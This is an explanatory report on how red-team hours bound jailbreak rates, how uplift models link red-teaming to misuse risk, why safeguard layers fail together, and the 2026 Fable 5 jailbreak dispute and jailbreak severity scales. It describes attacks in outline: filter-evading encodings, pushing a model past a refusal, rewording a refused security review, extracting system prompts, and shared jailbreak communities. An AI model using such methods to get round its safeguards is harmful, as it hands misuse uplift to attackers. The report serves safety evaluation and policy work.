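A programme that finds nothing still puts a limit on how easy the safeguards can be to break. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance of finding none in T hours is then:

e^(−rT)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of finding nothing in a programme of that length falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, that chance would be below 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/T. FAR.AI used the same rule for models it could not jailbreak, with attempts in place of hours.

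If red-teamers find no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, the upper bound on the rate is about one per 1,000 hours. Anthropic is uncertain about its hours, but this changes the bound only moderately, from one per 1,080 hours at the bottom of its range to one per 2,480 at the top. The bound is one per 580 hours for the 1,736 hours on the final system, and one per 330 for 1,000 hours of the Fable 5 bounty. The true rates could be far lower or even zero.

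The calculation treats every hour as equally likely to produce a jailbreak, which can't be right for a group that ranges from newcomers to full-time bug hunters. If only 5% of the hours came from people able to find a universal jailbreak, the other 95% provide no evidence about what such people can do. With only 150 useful hours left, the bound becomes one universal jailbreak per 50 hours, little more than a working week for one capable person.

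| Share of the 3,000 hours from capable people | Useful hours | 95% upper bound on their rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | One per 1,000 hours |
| 20% | 600 | One per 200 hours |
| 5% | 150 | One per 50 hours |
| 1% | 30 | One per 10 hours |

The testers' skill therefore affects the bound much more than the method of counting hours does. An error in Anthropic's log-based estimate might change the bound by a factor of two, but the share of capable testers could change it by a factor of 20 or more.

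Nobody knows that share for the first bounty. Applicants answered open-ended questions, and Anthropic used Claude 3 Opus to score the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited the highest scorers, most of whom had jailbroken AI models before. That experience is only weak evidence of ability here, because most models at the time had no dedicated classifiers to get past.

Anthropic's later bounties give better evidence of participants' skill. Participants found four universal jailbreaks for the older classifiers, so such programmes attract some capable people. But experts outside the bounty broke the cascade after participants had failed to, so the programmes also miss some people with relevant skills.

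Finding a single jailbreak changes the upper bound on the discovery rate only a little. The February demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, which gives an upper bound of about one per 780 hours. Finding none in 3,000 hours would give a bound of one per 1,000 hours.

### Why the rate of discovery is unlikely to be constant

The demonstration is also evidence against a constant rate of success. Four participants cleared all eight levels, and all four did so in the last two of the seven days. If the rate had been constant and people had worked equally hard each day, the chance of this would have been (2/7)⁴, or less than 1%.

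If the hours were spread evenly over the week, participants had worked for about 2,600 hours by the end of the fifth day without anyone clearing the last level. If Anthropic had applied the formula then, it would have calculated an upper bound of one success per 880 hours. Over the next two days, four participants succeeded in roughly 1,060 hours, or about one per 260 hours, more than three times the bound. Participants had to pass the levels in order and could build on what had already worked, so one would expect successes to come late. The prizes Anthropic announced on the third day may also have contributed.

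When attacks take sustained work, many short efforts can't replace a long one. The first bounty averaged about 26 hours per active participant, and the demonstration about 11. The universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier took one person 100 hours. A programme where everyone gave up after 26 hours would probably miss an attack like that, even if it totalled 10,000 hours. Real participants don't all stop at the average, so it matters how long the most persistent ones kept going, which can't be worked out from Anthropic's total.

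People tend to start with the techniques they already know, and many of them know the same ones. If 100 participants each spend their first five hours on the same public attacks, the programme records 500 hours, but its organisers learn little more than they would from five. Once the familiar techniques have failed, later hours from the same people may be less productive unless someone invents a new approach.

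Some red-teaming effort isn't directed at the safeguards. The most successful reports in the first bounty mainly exploited the automated grading, and the hours spent on that didn't test how well the classifiers withstand someone who needs working instructions.

Events outside a programme can change the rate abruptly. When a new technique becomes public, an attack that took an expert hours may take minutes, as UK AISI's attack on Model A did. Human hours also don't limit what automated attacks can achieve, as AISI showed with its automated jailbreaking technique of February 2026.

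### What a comparable report of effort would state

To make their hours comparable, testers would have to publish:

- How they counted, including the length of any time buckets and whether thinking, preparation and work on other models are part of the total.
- How many people took part, how many hours each of them worked, and how long the most persistent ones continued.
- What the testers had achieved before, particularly against systems with similar safeguards.
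- What they could see of the safeguards, what feedback they received, and which tools or existing attacks they brought with them.
- The number of queries and the running time of automated tools, separately from human hours.
- The exact version of the model and its safeguards, with the date of every change during the test.
- The questions a jailbreak had to answer, the detail required, and how the testers decided when to stop.

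The hours of testers who gave up matter as much as the hours of those who succeeded. If a report lists how long each tester worked and whether they found a jailbreak, readers can estimate the chance of success in the first ten hours, the next ten and so on, without assuming a constant rate. Medical researchers use the same approach when some patients leave a trial before it ends. Such a list would also make UK AISI's times comparable with Anthropic's totals, because both kinds of figure could be calculated from it.

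Past achievements are an imperfect guide to testers' skill, so a better check is to give the same testers an older system that people have already broken. If they break it quickly and then fail against the new one, that is good evidence that the new safeguards are stronger. If they can't break the old one either, their hours on the new system show very little. Anthropic came close to this by running similar bounties on successive systems, but it changed half of the questions and doesn't say how many people took part in more than one bounty.

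An attacker could not learn from any of these items how to get past the safeguards. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues published many of them, though not each participant's hours, for a prototype that Anthropic never intended to release in that form. For Fable 5, a far more capable model with hundreds of millions of potential users, Anthropic has given a rough total and the kinds of organisation that contributed to it.

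## What does a red-team result say about the risk from real attackers?

Red-teaming hours indicate how hard testers found it to get past a model's safeguards. The harm after release also depends on how many people try to misuse the model, what they need from it and how soon they give up. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), red-teaming can measure how difficult reaching a dangerous capability is, but researchers still have to work out how that difficulty relates to overall risk.

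In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), including staff of UK AISI, propose one way to connect red-team results to the risk from real attackers. They describe each step a hypothetical developer would take, but don't apply the method to a real model.

### From hours of attack to expected harm

The example covers only novice attackers, who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by a particular route.

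Specialists in that threat first write a set of harmful requests, which should cover each stage of the route in about the proportions a real attacker would need. The staff who build the safeguards don't see these requests, so they can't tune the safeguards to the test. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to red-teamers, the developer can use safer substitutes, but it has to justify the switch.

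Red-teamers then try to get the requests answered, in any order and with any wording. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unsafeguarded baseline gives. Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards. This curve is more informative than the time to the first jailbreak because it continues after that success. It climbs slowly and steadily if the red-teamer needs a new trick for every request, whereas a universal jailbreak makes it rise steeply after a long flat stretch.

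Repeated account bans during this test would leave red-teamers less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results erratic. The developer therefore leaves the accounts open and tells red-teamers when it would have banned them. For each of these bans, it increases the red-teamer's recorded time by the time needed to get a new account. A separate red team estimates how long that takes by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Specialists then adjust the estimate for illegal methods, such as using a stolen identity, which red-teamers can't try.

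The test also has to account for updates to the safeguards. The hypothetical developer updates the safeguards on its live product every 24 hours. In that time, a red-teamer with a working jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests, but a real novice could put only a few answers to use. During the test, the developer therefore also updates the safeguards after every three requests that a red-teamer fulfils.

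The developer combines the adjusted curves into a trend and puts it into an "uplift model", which estimates the harm the release would add each year:

added harm = a × D × (P_guarded − P_none)

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average harm from a successful one. P_guarded is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the safeguarded model, and P_none is the chance without it. Both are averages over how long attackers persist.

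The safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. Suppose an attacker with an unguarded model needs time t to reach a certain chance of success, and needs extra time E to get the same answers past the safeguards. Then:

p_guarded(t + E) = p_unguarded(t)

An attacker who never gives up will eventually get as far as they would have without the safeguards. In this model, safeguards prevent harm only because some attackers give up before they have put in the extra effort the safeguards require.

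The developer releases the model only if the added harm is below a threshold chosen in advance. Clymer and colleagues leave the developer to set this threshold, a large task that requires turning a phrase such as "low risk" into a number. For example, OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives the size of a disaster in deaths or dollars, but not the acceptable probability of one.

### An example with invented numbers

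Suppose that a novice can use two answers per working day. A project that needs 40 answers then takes 20 working days, or about a month, with an unguarded model. A typical red-teamer needs 32 days of evading safeguards to get the same 40 answers and loses four accounts in the process. In the separate test of bans, replacing an account took two days, so replacing four adds eight days. The attacker spends 40 days on evasion and 20 on the project, so a month's work takes three months. If the curve keeps the same slope, every project takes three times as long.

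The next table adds invented figures for how long attackers persist and how often they succeed.

| Attacker gives up after | Share of attackers | Success without the model | Success with the unguarded model | Success with the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 9 months | 10% | 0.5% | 8% | 2% |
| Weighted average | | 0.08% | 1.7% | 0.35% |

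The last column follows from the delay. An attacker who spends three months with the guarded model gets as far as they would in one month with the unguarded one, so their chance of success is 0.5%. Someone who quits after a month has made only about a week's progress, which is too little to succeed.

With 10 attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success, the expected toll is 8 deaths a year without the model, 170 with the unguarded model and 35 with the guarded one. Releasing the guarded model therefore adds 27 expected deaths a year, compared with 162 for the unguarded one. If the developer had set its threshold at 50, it could release the guarded model.

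Now suppose that red-teamers spend the same 40 days but find a universal jailbreak, so later answers take no further work to unlock. For the first 40 requests, the two sets of safeguards look equally strong. But an attacker who persists for nine months now has seven months left for the project, which raises their chance of success from 2% to about 6% (by linear interpolation between the table's figures). The release then adds 67 expected deaths a year and fails the test. Two models that take the same time to jailbreak can therefore pose different risks, depending on what attackers have to do after their first success.

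The developer also has to keep the estimate current after release. In Clymer and colleagues' example, red-teamers keep looking for weaknesses, follow what people post online and check black markets. The developer buys a jailbreak if its price falls to what a novice might pay. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

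Responding within a month may be fast enough even when a universal jailbreak is already circulating, because attackers still need time to finish their projects and the risk rises gradually. In a simulation with illustrative settings, risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. That figure depends on assumptions about how long an attack takes, so it doesn't apply to faster threats. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a developer probably couldn't respond in time to harm that takes only a few days, and that their argument is hard to make when a handful of requests is enough to cause harm. The argument suits a long laboratory project much better than a cyberattack that depends on one piece of code.

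### Requests, testers and the number of attackers

The uplift model measures an attacker's progress by the number of requests fulfilled, which treats all requests as equally useful. Red-teamers can also start with the easiest requests, which makes the safeguards look weaker than they would be against a novice who needs answers in a particular order. That error overstates the risk, but leaving out a route to harm is more serious because the test results won't show that it's missing. When there are many routes, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing requests that are especially close to harmless work, since those should be the hardest for a classifier to block. If red-teamers can't get even those answered, they probably can't get the others answered either. A developer could check this by trying each successful jailbreak on requests from other routes.

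Red-teamers stand in for attackers, so the safety case requires them to be more competent than novices on average and at least as well equipped. The developer pays them a bonus for breaking the safeguards, gives them no shares in the company and drops contractors who do much worse than their peers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also recommends giving the red team extra advantages, because a malicious actor might put in far more effort than the red team does.

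Attackers' persistence is harder to reproduce in a red-team test than their skill. In the invented example, the 10% of attackers who continue for nine months account for more than half of the deaths expected with the guarded model. Active participants in Anthropic's first bug bounty spent about 26 hours each, well short of the two weeks that define a single attempt. A developer with such data would have to guess most of the relevant curve. Partly for this reason, Clymer and colleagues recommend letting red-teamers work for months after release.

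Some tests imitate ordinary attackers instead. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes a test in which a simulated lone individual worked through scenarios about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats with several leading models. The testers used only conversation and persuasion, without technical jailbreaks. This is a reasonable way to find out what most people would get from a model, but a safety case needs an upper limit on what attackers could get. An expert's results are closer to that limit, because a novice who obtains an expert's jailbreak can use it without the same skill.

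The example also assumes that only novices following one route could push the risk above the threshold. OpenAI's cyber safeguards have to work against professional hackers, too. A developer would need a separate argument for professionals, with different estimates of what they can do unaided and how long they keep trying.

Red-teaming provides only the delay, E. The developer needs human studies or expert judgement to estimate how often people succeed with and without the unguarded model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should measure this uplift directly, and object that current evaluations emphasize fixed benchmarks, outside annotators and red-teaming.

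The number of attackers and the damage they would do are even less certain. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* shows how to estimate them from historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. It considers AI that helps people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering plan an attack, and that raises by 10 percentage points the share of them who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year.

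Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. When the possible disaster is that large, even good safeguards can leave many expected deaths. If they prevented nine-tenths of the increase in risk, about 1,200 expected deaths a year would remain.

Estimates of cyber risk vary widely. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a pilot survey of security experts and skilled forecasters about AI that would let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits. The median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled when respondents assumed such AI was widely available, and median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold. Uncertainty that large could easily determine whether a model is released. In the invented example, doubling the number of attempts raises the added deaths from 27 to 54,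 which is above the threshold, even though the red-team result stays the same.

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and say that some of its assumptions are false. They recommend choosing each input cautiously, so that errors overstate the risk. But these overstatements multiply. If a developer doubles the number of attempts, the damage and the added chance of success, the estimate rises eightfold, from 27 added deaths to 216. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations like this could end up "crying wolf". The final number is therefore weak evidence that a release is safe or unsafe unless it is far from the threshold. The model is more useful for finding which inputs the decision depends on, and for checking whether a new jailbreak changes the answer.

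### Why layers do not simply multiply

Multiplying the layers' separate failure rates overstates the protection when the layers miss the same attacks, and the error can be large. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, one request in 1,000 gets past all three, but if all three layers miss the same requests, one in 10 does.

Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of harmful requests when tested by itself, but a request that passes one layer passes each later layer half the time. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, 100 pass the first layer, 50 pass the second, and 25 pass the third. Multiplying the three miss rates would give 1 request, so the stack lets through 25 times as many as that calculation predicts.

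Repeated attempts widen the difference. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10% if the success rate per attempt is one in 1,000, and about 92% if it is 25 in 1,000.

Safeguard layers fail together partly because one disguise can get past several of them. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which researchers concealed requests in a form that the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok could not decode. The filters let the requests through, and the models decoded them and supplied the forbidden information despite their refusal training.

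Bans also depend on the other layers. The hypothetical developer's system bans an account after the classifiers flag repeated suspicious requests. An attack that the classifiers can't detect isn't recorded as an incident, so it doesn't trigger a ban. A developer that assumes its classifiers stop 90% of attackers and its bans stop 90% of the rest could be counting some of the same successes twice.

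Clymer and colleagues' procedure avoids much of this problem. Their red-teamers face refusal training and classifiers together, and the developer adds time for a ban only when the system would have imposed one. The only thing the developer tests separately is how long a banned person needs to get a new account.

The miss rates of successive layers can be multiplied if each rate is measured on the attacks that got past the earlier layers. In Anthropic's 2025 comparison, adding an output classifier cut the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer from 2% to 0.5%, so the classifier missed about a quarter of what the earlier layers had let through. That is the right rate to use for those prompts, but it could be different for a new kind of attack.

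Developers can also choose layers that are likely to make different mistakes, as Anthropic did when it paired a linear probe with a classifier in 2026. Offline monitoring can look across weeks of conversation for a pattern that no single request would reveal. A third classifier with the same training data as the first two would probably add much less protection than one would expect from its own test score.

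### How real attackers differ from testers

Bans slow real attackers down, and a report to the police could have far worse consequences for them. Red-teamers don't face that danger, so a test can't measure how many people it deters. The uplift model assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, so it leaves out deterrence, which makes the release look more dangerous than it is. It also leaves out people who would try only because they had heard that a new AI model could help them, which makes the release look safer than it is.

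Red-teamers usually find out whether an answer is good. In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, they can submit an answer every five minutes and see its score. This is a cautious choice, because it makes their task easier than a real novice's. Clymer and colleagues also describe a more realistic version, in which red-teamers don't know the right answer and lose a lot of time for each wrong one, as a novice would after following bad instructions. Both versions assume that red-teamers don't know the answers in advance, which stops being true once they see the same questions repeatedly.

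How much this difference protects the public depends on the field. A novice following instructions for a laboratory procedure may need weeks to discover that a step is wrong, while someone with a piece of attack code can often run it to see whether it works. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks accounts for the problem by counting a method that produces many faulty outputs as a smaller gain if an expert has to pick out the ones that work.

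A tester's average time is most misleading when attackers share methods. The uplift model treats attempts as independent, but one person's jailbreak can reduce everyone else's evasion time almost to zero. According to Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026), the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator runs an online community of more than 20,000 members who develop jailbreaks together. If testers in a bounty find nothing in 3,000 hours, the true rate could still be one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a community of this size would find about 20 if every member spent one hour on the model. Most members may lack the skill, and the true rate may be far lower, but many more people can attack a released model than take part in any test.

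A shared method can also spread between companies. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published a warning about two jailbreaks that worked with the same wording on several AI services. One of them affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok.

Posting jailbreaks publicly also helps defenders, because developers can train their classifiers on them. A public jailbreak may therefore stop working before a novice has finished a long project. A method shared privately among a few people could last much longer. The price of jailbreaks on black markets is therefore a useful measurement, since a rising price would suggest that working methods have become scarce.

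If one model refuses an attacker, the attacker may use another. Amazon reported a bypass in Fable 5, but less capable models, including the open Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws, according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*. Where a substitute exists, the release adds less risk. Suppose that in the invented example an open model already gives attackers a 0.4% chance of success after three months and 1.5% after nine. Expected deaths without the new release are then 27 a year instead of 8, so the release adds 8 instead of 27. The total with the release is 35 in both cases. A developer could therefore meet its threshold for added risk because other models had become more dangerous.

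In the uplift model, attackers send the guarded model every request they would have sent an unguarded one. Attackers could also combine models, using an open model for the easy steps and the guarded model only for the hard ones. If only five of the 40 requests in the example needed the stronger model, evasion at the same pace would take five days instead of 40, and the month-long project would take 25 working days instead of 60. The hard requests may also be the best defended, which would reduce the time saved. Red-teamers could measure the effect of combining models if the test let them use other models for some requests and gave them credit for the whole project.

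### The June claims about Fable 5 and the record of misuse

Public claims of jailbreaks are evidence from outside a test, but they are often hard to verify. Within days of Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Pliny claimed to have "liberated" the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that he claimed to have obtained useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. He posted screenshots and what he said was the model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that shape its behaviour.

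Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company examined the examples and said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It also said that Pliny had persuaded the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models and does not switch off the separate classifiers.

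The screenshots that Pliny presented as evidence don't establish which model wrote the answers or whether the answers would help an attacker. Anthropic's rebuttal rests on its own examination, and SecurityWeek reports no independent check of either account. One possible explanation for the disputed outputs is that Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. An answer from Opus 4.8 could look like a successful attack on Fable 5 even though the classifier had correctly blocked the request. An outside specialist could settle much of the dispute with the full prompts, the server records and the unguarded model's answers to the same questions.

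Extracting the system prompt is a poor measure of danger, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't treat their disclosure as a cybersecurity risk. Persuading the model to continue after a refusal is more relevant, because it means that one layer of safeguards failed. According to Anthropic, the remaining layers still kept dangerous material from getting out. If that is right, the episode is a small example of defence in depth working, and the answers would have scored close to zero in a safeguard evaluation.

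Anthropic also said that a wider review of recent use had found no evidence that anyone had circumvented its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. Unlike a red-team exercise, this review provides evidence about actual users, but it covers only the first days after the launch. Even the shortest attempt in the safety case takes two weeks, so nobody could have completed one in that time. The review could also have missed attacks that Anthropic's systems did not detect. Finding no such misuse over several months would be much stronger evidence, especially about long projects.

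Developers' records of misuse could improve the weakest inputs to the uplift model. The number of people banned for pursuing a particular kind of weapon gives a minimum for the number of attempts. The dates of their requests show how long they kept trying, and the content shows whether the test set was representative. These records overrepresent careless attackers, since skilled attackers are less likely to get caught. Developers could estimate how many attackers they miss by having red-teamers covertly attack the live service and counting how many of those attempts the monitors catch.

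## How is the severity of a jailbreak rated, and what did the Fable 5 case show?

In June 2026, a single reported jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks. The US government considered it a threat to national security, but Anthropic considered it a minor finding that gave attackers nothing new, and they had no agreed scale for rating its severity. Anthropic published a draft scale in July, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published another in November.

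### From release to suspension in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Amazon researchers soon found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent shortly afterwards, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The officials decided to restrict access, and President Trump approved. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the administration was also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, the less restricted version of the model.

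The export-control directive reached Anthropic on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. The United States had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Washington think tank CNAS.

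On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but also produces more false positives.

Anthropic also says that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, says CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post attributes only the general judgement to CAISI.

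### What the Amazon researchers showed

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was formerly the administration's AI czar, gave the most detailed public account of the government's position. Tom's Hardware reports that he posted it on X the day after the directive. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted model. He said the government warned Anthropic, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

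In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic didn't directly answer the charge that Amodei refused. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. After reviewing a report that it believed was the basis for the directive, Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic's officials made the same case to the administration in person and added that the finding did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems.

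Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, she said the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. The researchers then asked it to fix the code, and used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

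Her description of the scripts and Anthropic's later mention of code that demonstrates an exploit could refer to the same thing, though hers sounds more innocent. To check that a patch works, a tester often has to try to trigger the original flaw. The same script can then serve as a basic attack on unpatched software.

Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief now at the security startup Corridor, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse its decision. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that security leaders at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos supported it, and that the group said the problem Amazon had found exists in other leading models too. The signatories also argued that withdrawing the best tools hurts defenders while adversaries advance, and Fortune (2026) reports that they cited the growing capabilities of Chinese models. Nearly 150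 people had signed by 16 June. Stamos told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research".

Anthropic's strongest evidence came from running the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in the report. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. These results are good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new, although Anthropic ran the tests itself.

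But the comparison doesn't address Sacks's main concern, which was that the jailbreak got past the barrier between Fable 5 and the unrestricted model. Amazon's examples contained flaws that many models can find, so they couldn't have shown what Fable 5 would do with harder ones. The same rewording might also have led Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that only a model of its strength can find. To check, a tester could take code with flaws that Mythos 5 finds and weaker models miss, then see whether a jailbroken Fable 5 finds them. Anthropic's account doesn't describe such a test. It says the reported technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but that claim covers only what the researchers obtained.

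The comparison also doesn't support the claim that the finding revealed no flaw in the safeguards. Anthropic itself says the technique unlocked a behaviour inside Fable 5's safety margin, which the classifiers are supposed to block. Fable 5 refused one version of the request and fulfilled another, so the safeguards failed to enforce that margin, even if the consequences were trivial.

A more capable jailbreak of Fable 5 may already have been on record. CNAS reports that, according to Fable 5's model card, UK AISI developed a single-turn jailbreak within hours and extended it to multi-turn agentic tasks within days. Anthropic presumably didn't count it as universal, since it said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. This account doesn't make clear how broadly the jailbreak worked, but it worked on longer tasks without the manual steps that Moussouris describes. Anthropic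 still released the model, whereas the Amazon finding led to a worldwide suspension.

The return of Fable 5 didn't settle whether Sacks or Anthropic was right. Sacks had said the restriction would end once Anthropic patched the jailbreak, and it did. Anthropic had said the blocked behaviour was routine defensive work, and its new classifier blocks more of that work.

### Anthropic's draft scale

The existence of a jailbreak is weak evidence by itself that a model is unsafe, because testers can nearly always find one. Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Anthropic warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. Developers and governments therefore need a way to distinguish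 trivial jailbreaks from dangerous ones.

Anthropic's proposal, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, covers only cybersecurity. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
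- Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A method that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public method gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

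Skill in hacking and skill with language models count separately. A jailbreak that helps experienced hackers do something they couldn't do before, but that only a specialist in language models can operate, scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. A jailbreak that any user can copy, but that only teaches beginners what experts know, would score low on capability gain and high on ease of weaponization.

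If capability gain is 0, the finding is CJS-0 however broad, easy or public it is. Otherwise, reviewers add the four scores to get an initial level, which they can raise but not lower. They can raise it if the developer has no quick fix, if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another, or if a single output is serious enough by itself. A narrow and unreliable jailbreak could qualify for the last reason if it revealed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

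Adding scores makes sense if each extra point on any axis multiplies the risk by roughly the same amount, but the draft gives no evidence that it does. With addition, a technique that is public, easy and broad but offers only a small capability gain can outrank a confidential one that unlocks expert-level attacks. That ranking may be right if thousands of people will use the first technique and nobody outside the laboratory will learn the second, but it could be badly wrong if the second leaks.

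*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. An example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is rated CJS-0 when it comes from ordinary tutorials.

Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple a power grid, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It hasn't tied any CJS level to suspending a model, the decision in dispute in June.

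### The Frontier Model Forum's scale

The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework is also limited to cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic contributed to it. Both follow the example of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 for about two decades.

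The Forum scores each of four axes from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope make up a jailbreak's severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. The Forum adds severity and likelihood to get a final rating, which runs from low to critical.

| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Forum's version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: nothing beyond existing tools; 4: expert-level output or a large speed-up for experts | 0: nothing beyond existing tools; 3: about as capable as the model without safeguards |
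| Range of tasks | 0: a single vulnerability; higher for more targets and types of attack | 0: one action or target; 3: at least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign |
| Effort to use | Higher if the user needs less skill with language models | 0: an expert must steer it; 3: a novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Effort to find | 0: months of specialist work, or confidential; full marks if public | 0: heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure; 3: anyone can look it up |
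| Effect of capability gain | A score of 0 ends the rating | A floor and a ceiling for the other scores |
| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

The biggest difference is at the top of the capability-gain axis. Anthropic's highest score depends on how useful the output is to an expert, while the Forum's depends on how closely the jailbroken model matches the unsafeguarded baseline, which is easier to measure. But the Forum's axis now compares the jailbroken model with other tools at 0 and with the unsafeguarded baseline at 3. A jailbreak that fully restores an old model's abilities therefore fits both scores if other tools have overtaken that model. The Forum treats a jailbreak that offers nothing new as outside the scale's purpose, so 0 would presumably apply.

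The Forum also gives capability gain more influence by having it limit the effect of the other scores, which should stop a trivial but famous trick from getting a high rating. In Anthropic's draft, capability gain limits the effect of the other scores only when it is 0.

The Forum says that developers should still handle a finding that scores 0 for capability gain, using their normal policies and the standard ratings for software flaws. For example, a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic adds little capability, because black-market services already sell such attacks. It could score higher if the model's attack worked better than the ones for sale.

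The Forum will test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and is asking for feedback until 21 December, according to Kumari's *Explained* (Business Standard, 9 November 2026). The Forum advises against relying on the scores in the meantime. Any score a developer quotes before then comes from a draft whose axes and cut-offs may still change.

### The Amazon finding and a universal jailbreak on both scales

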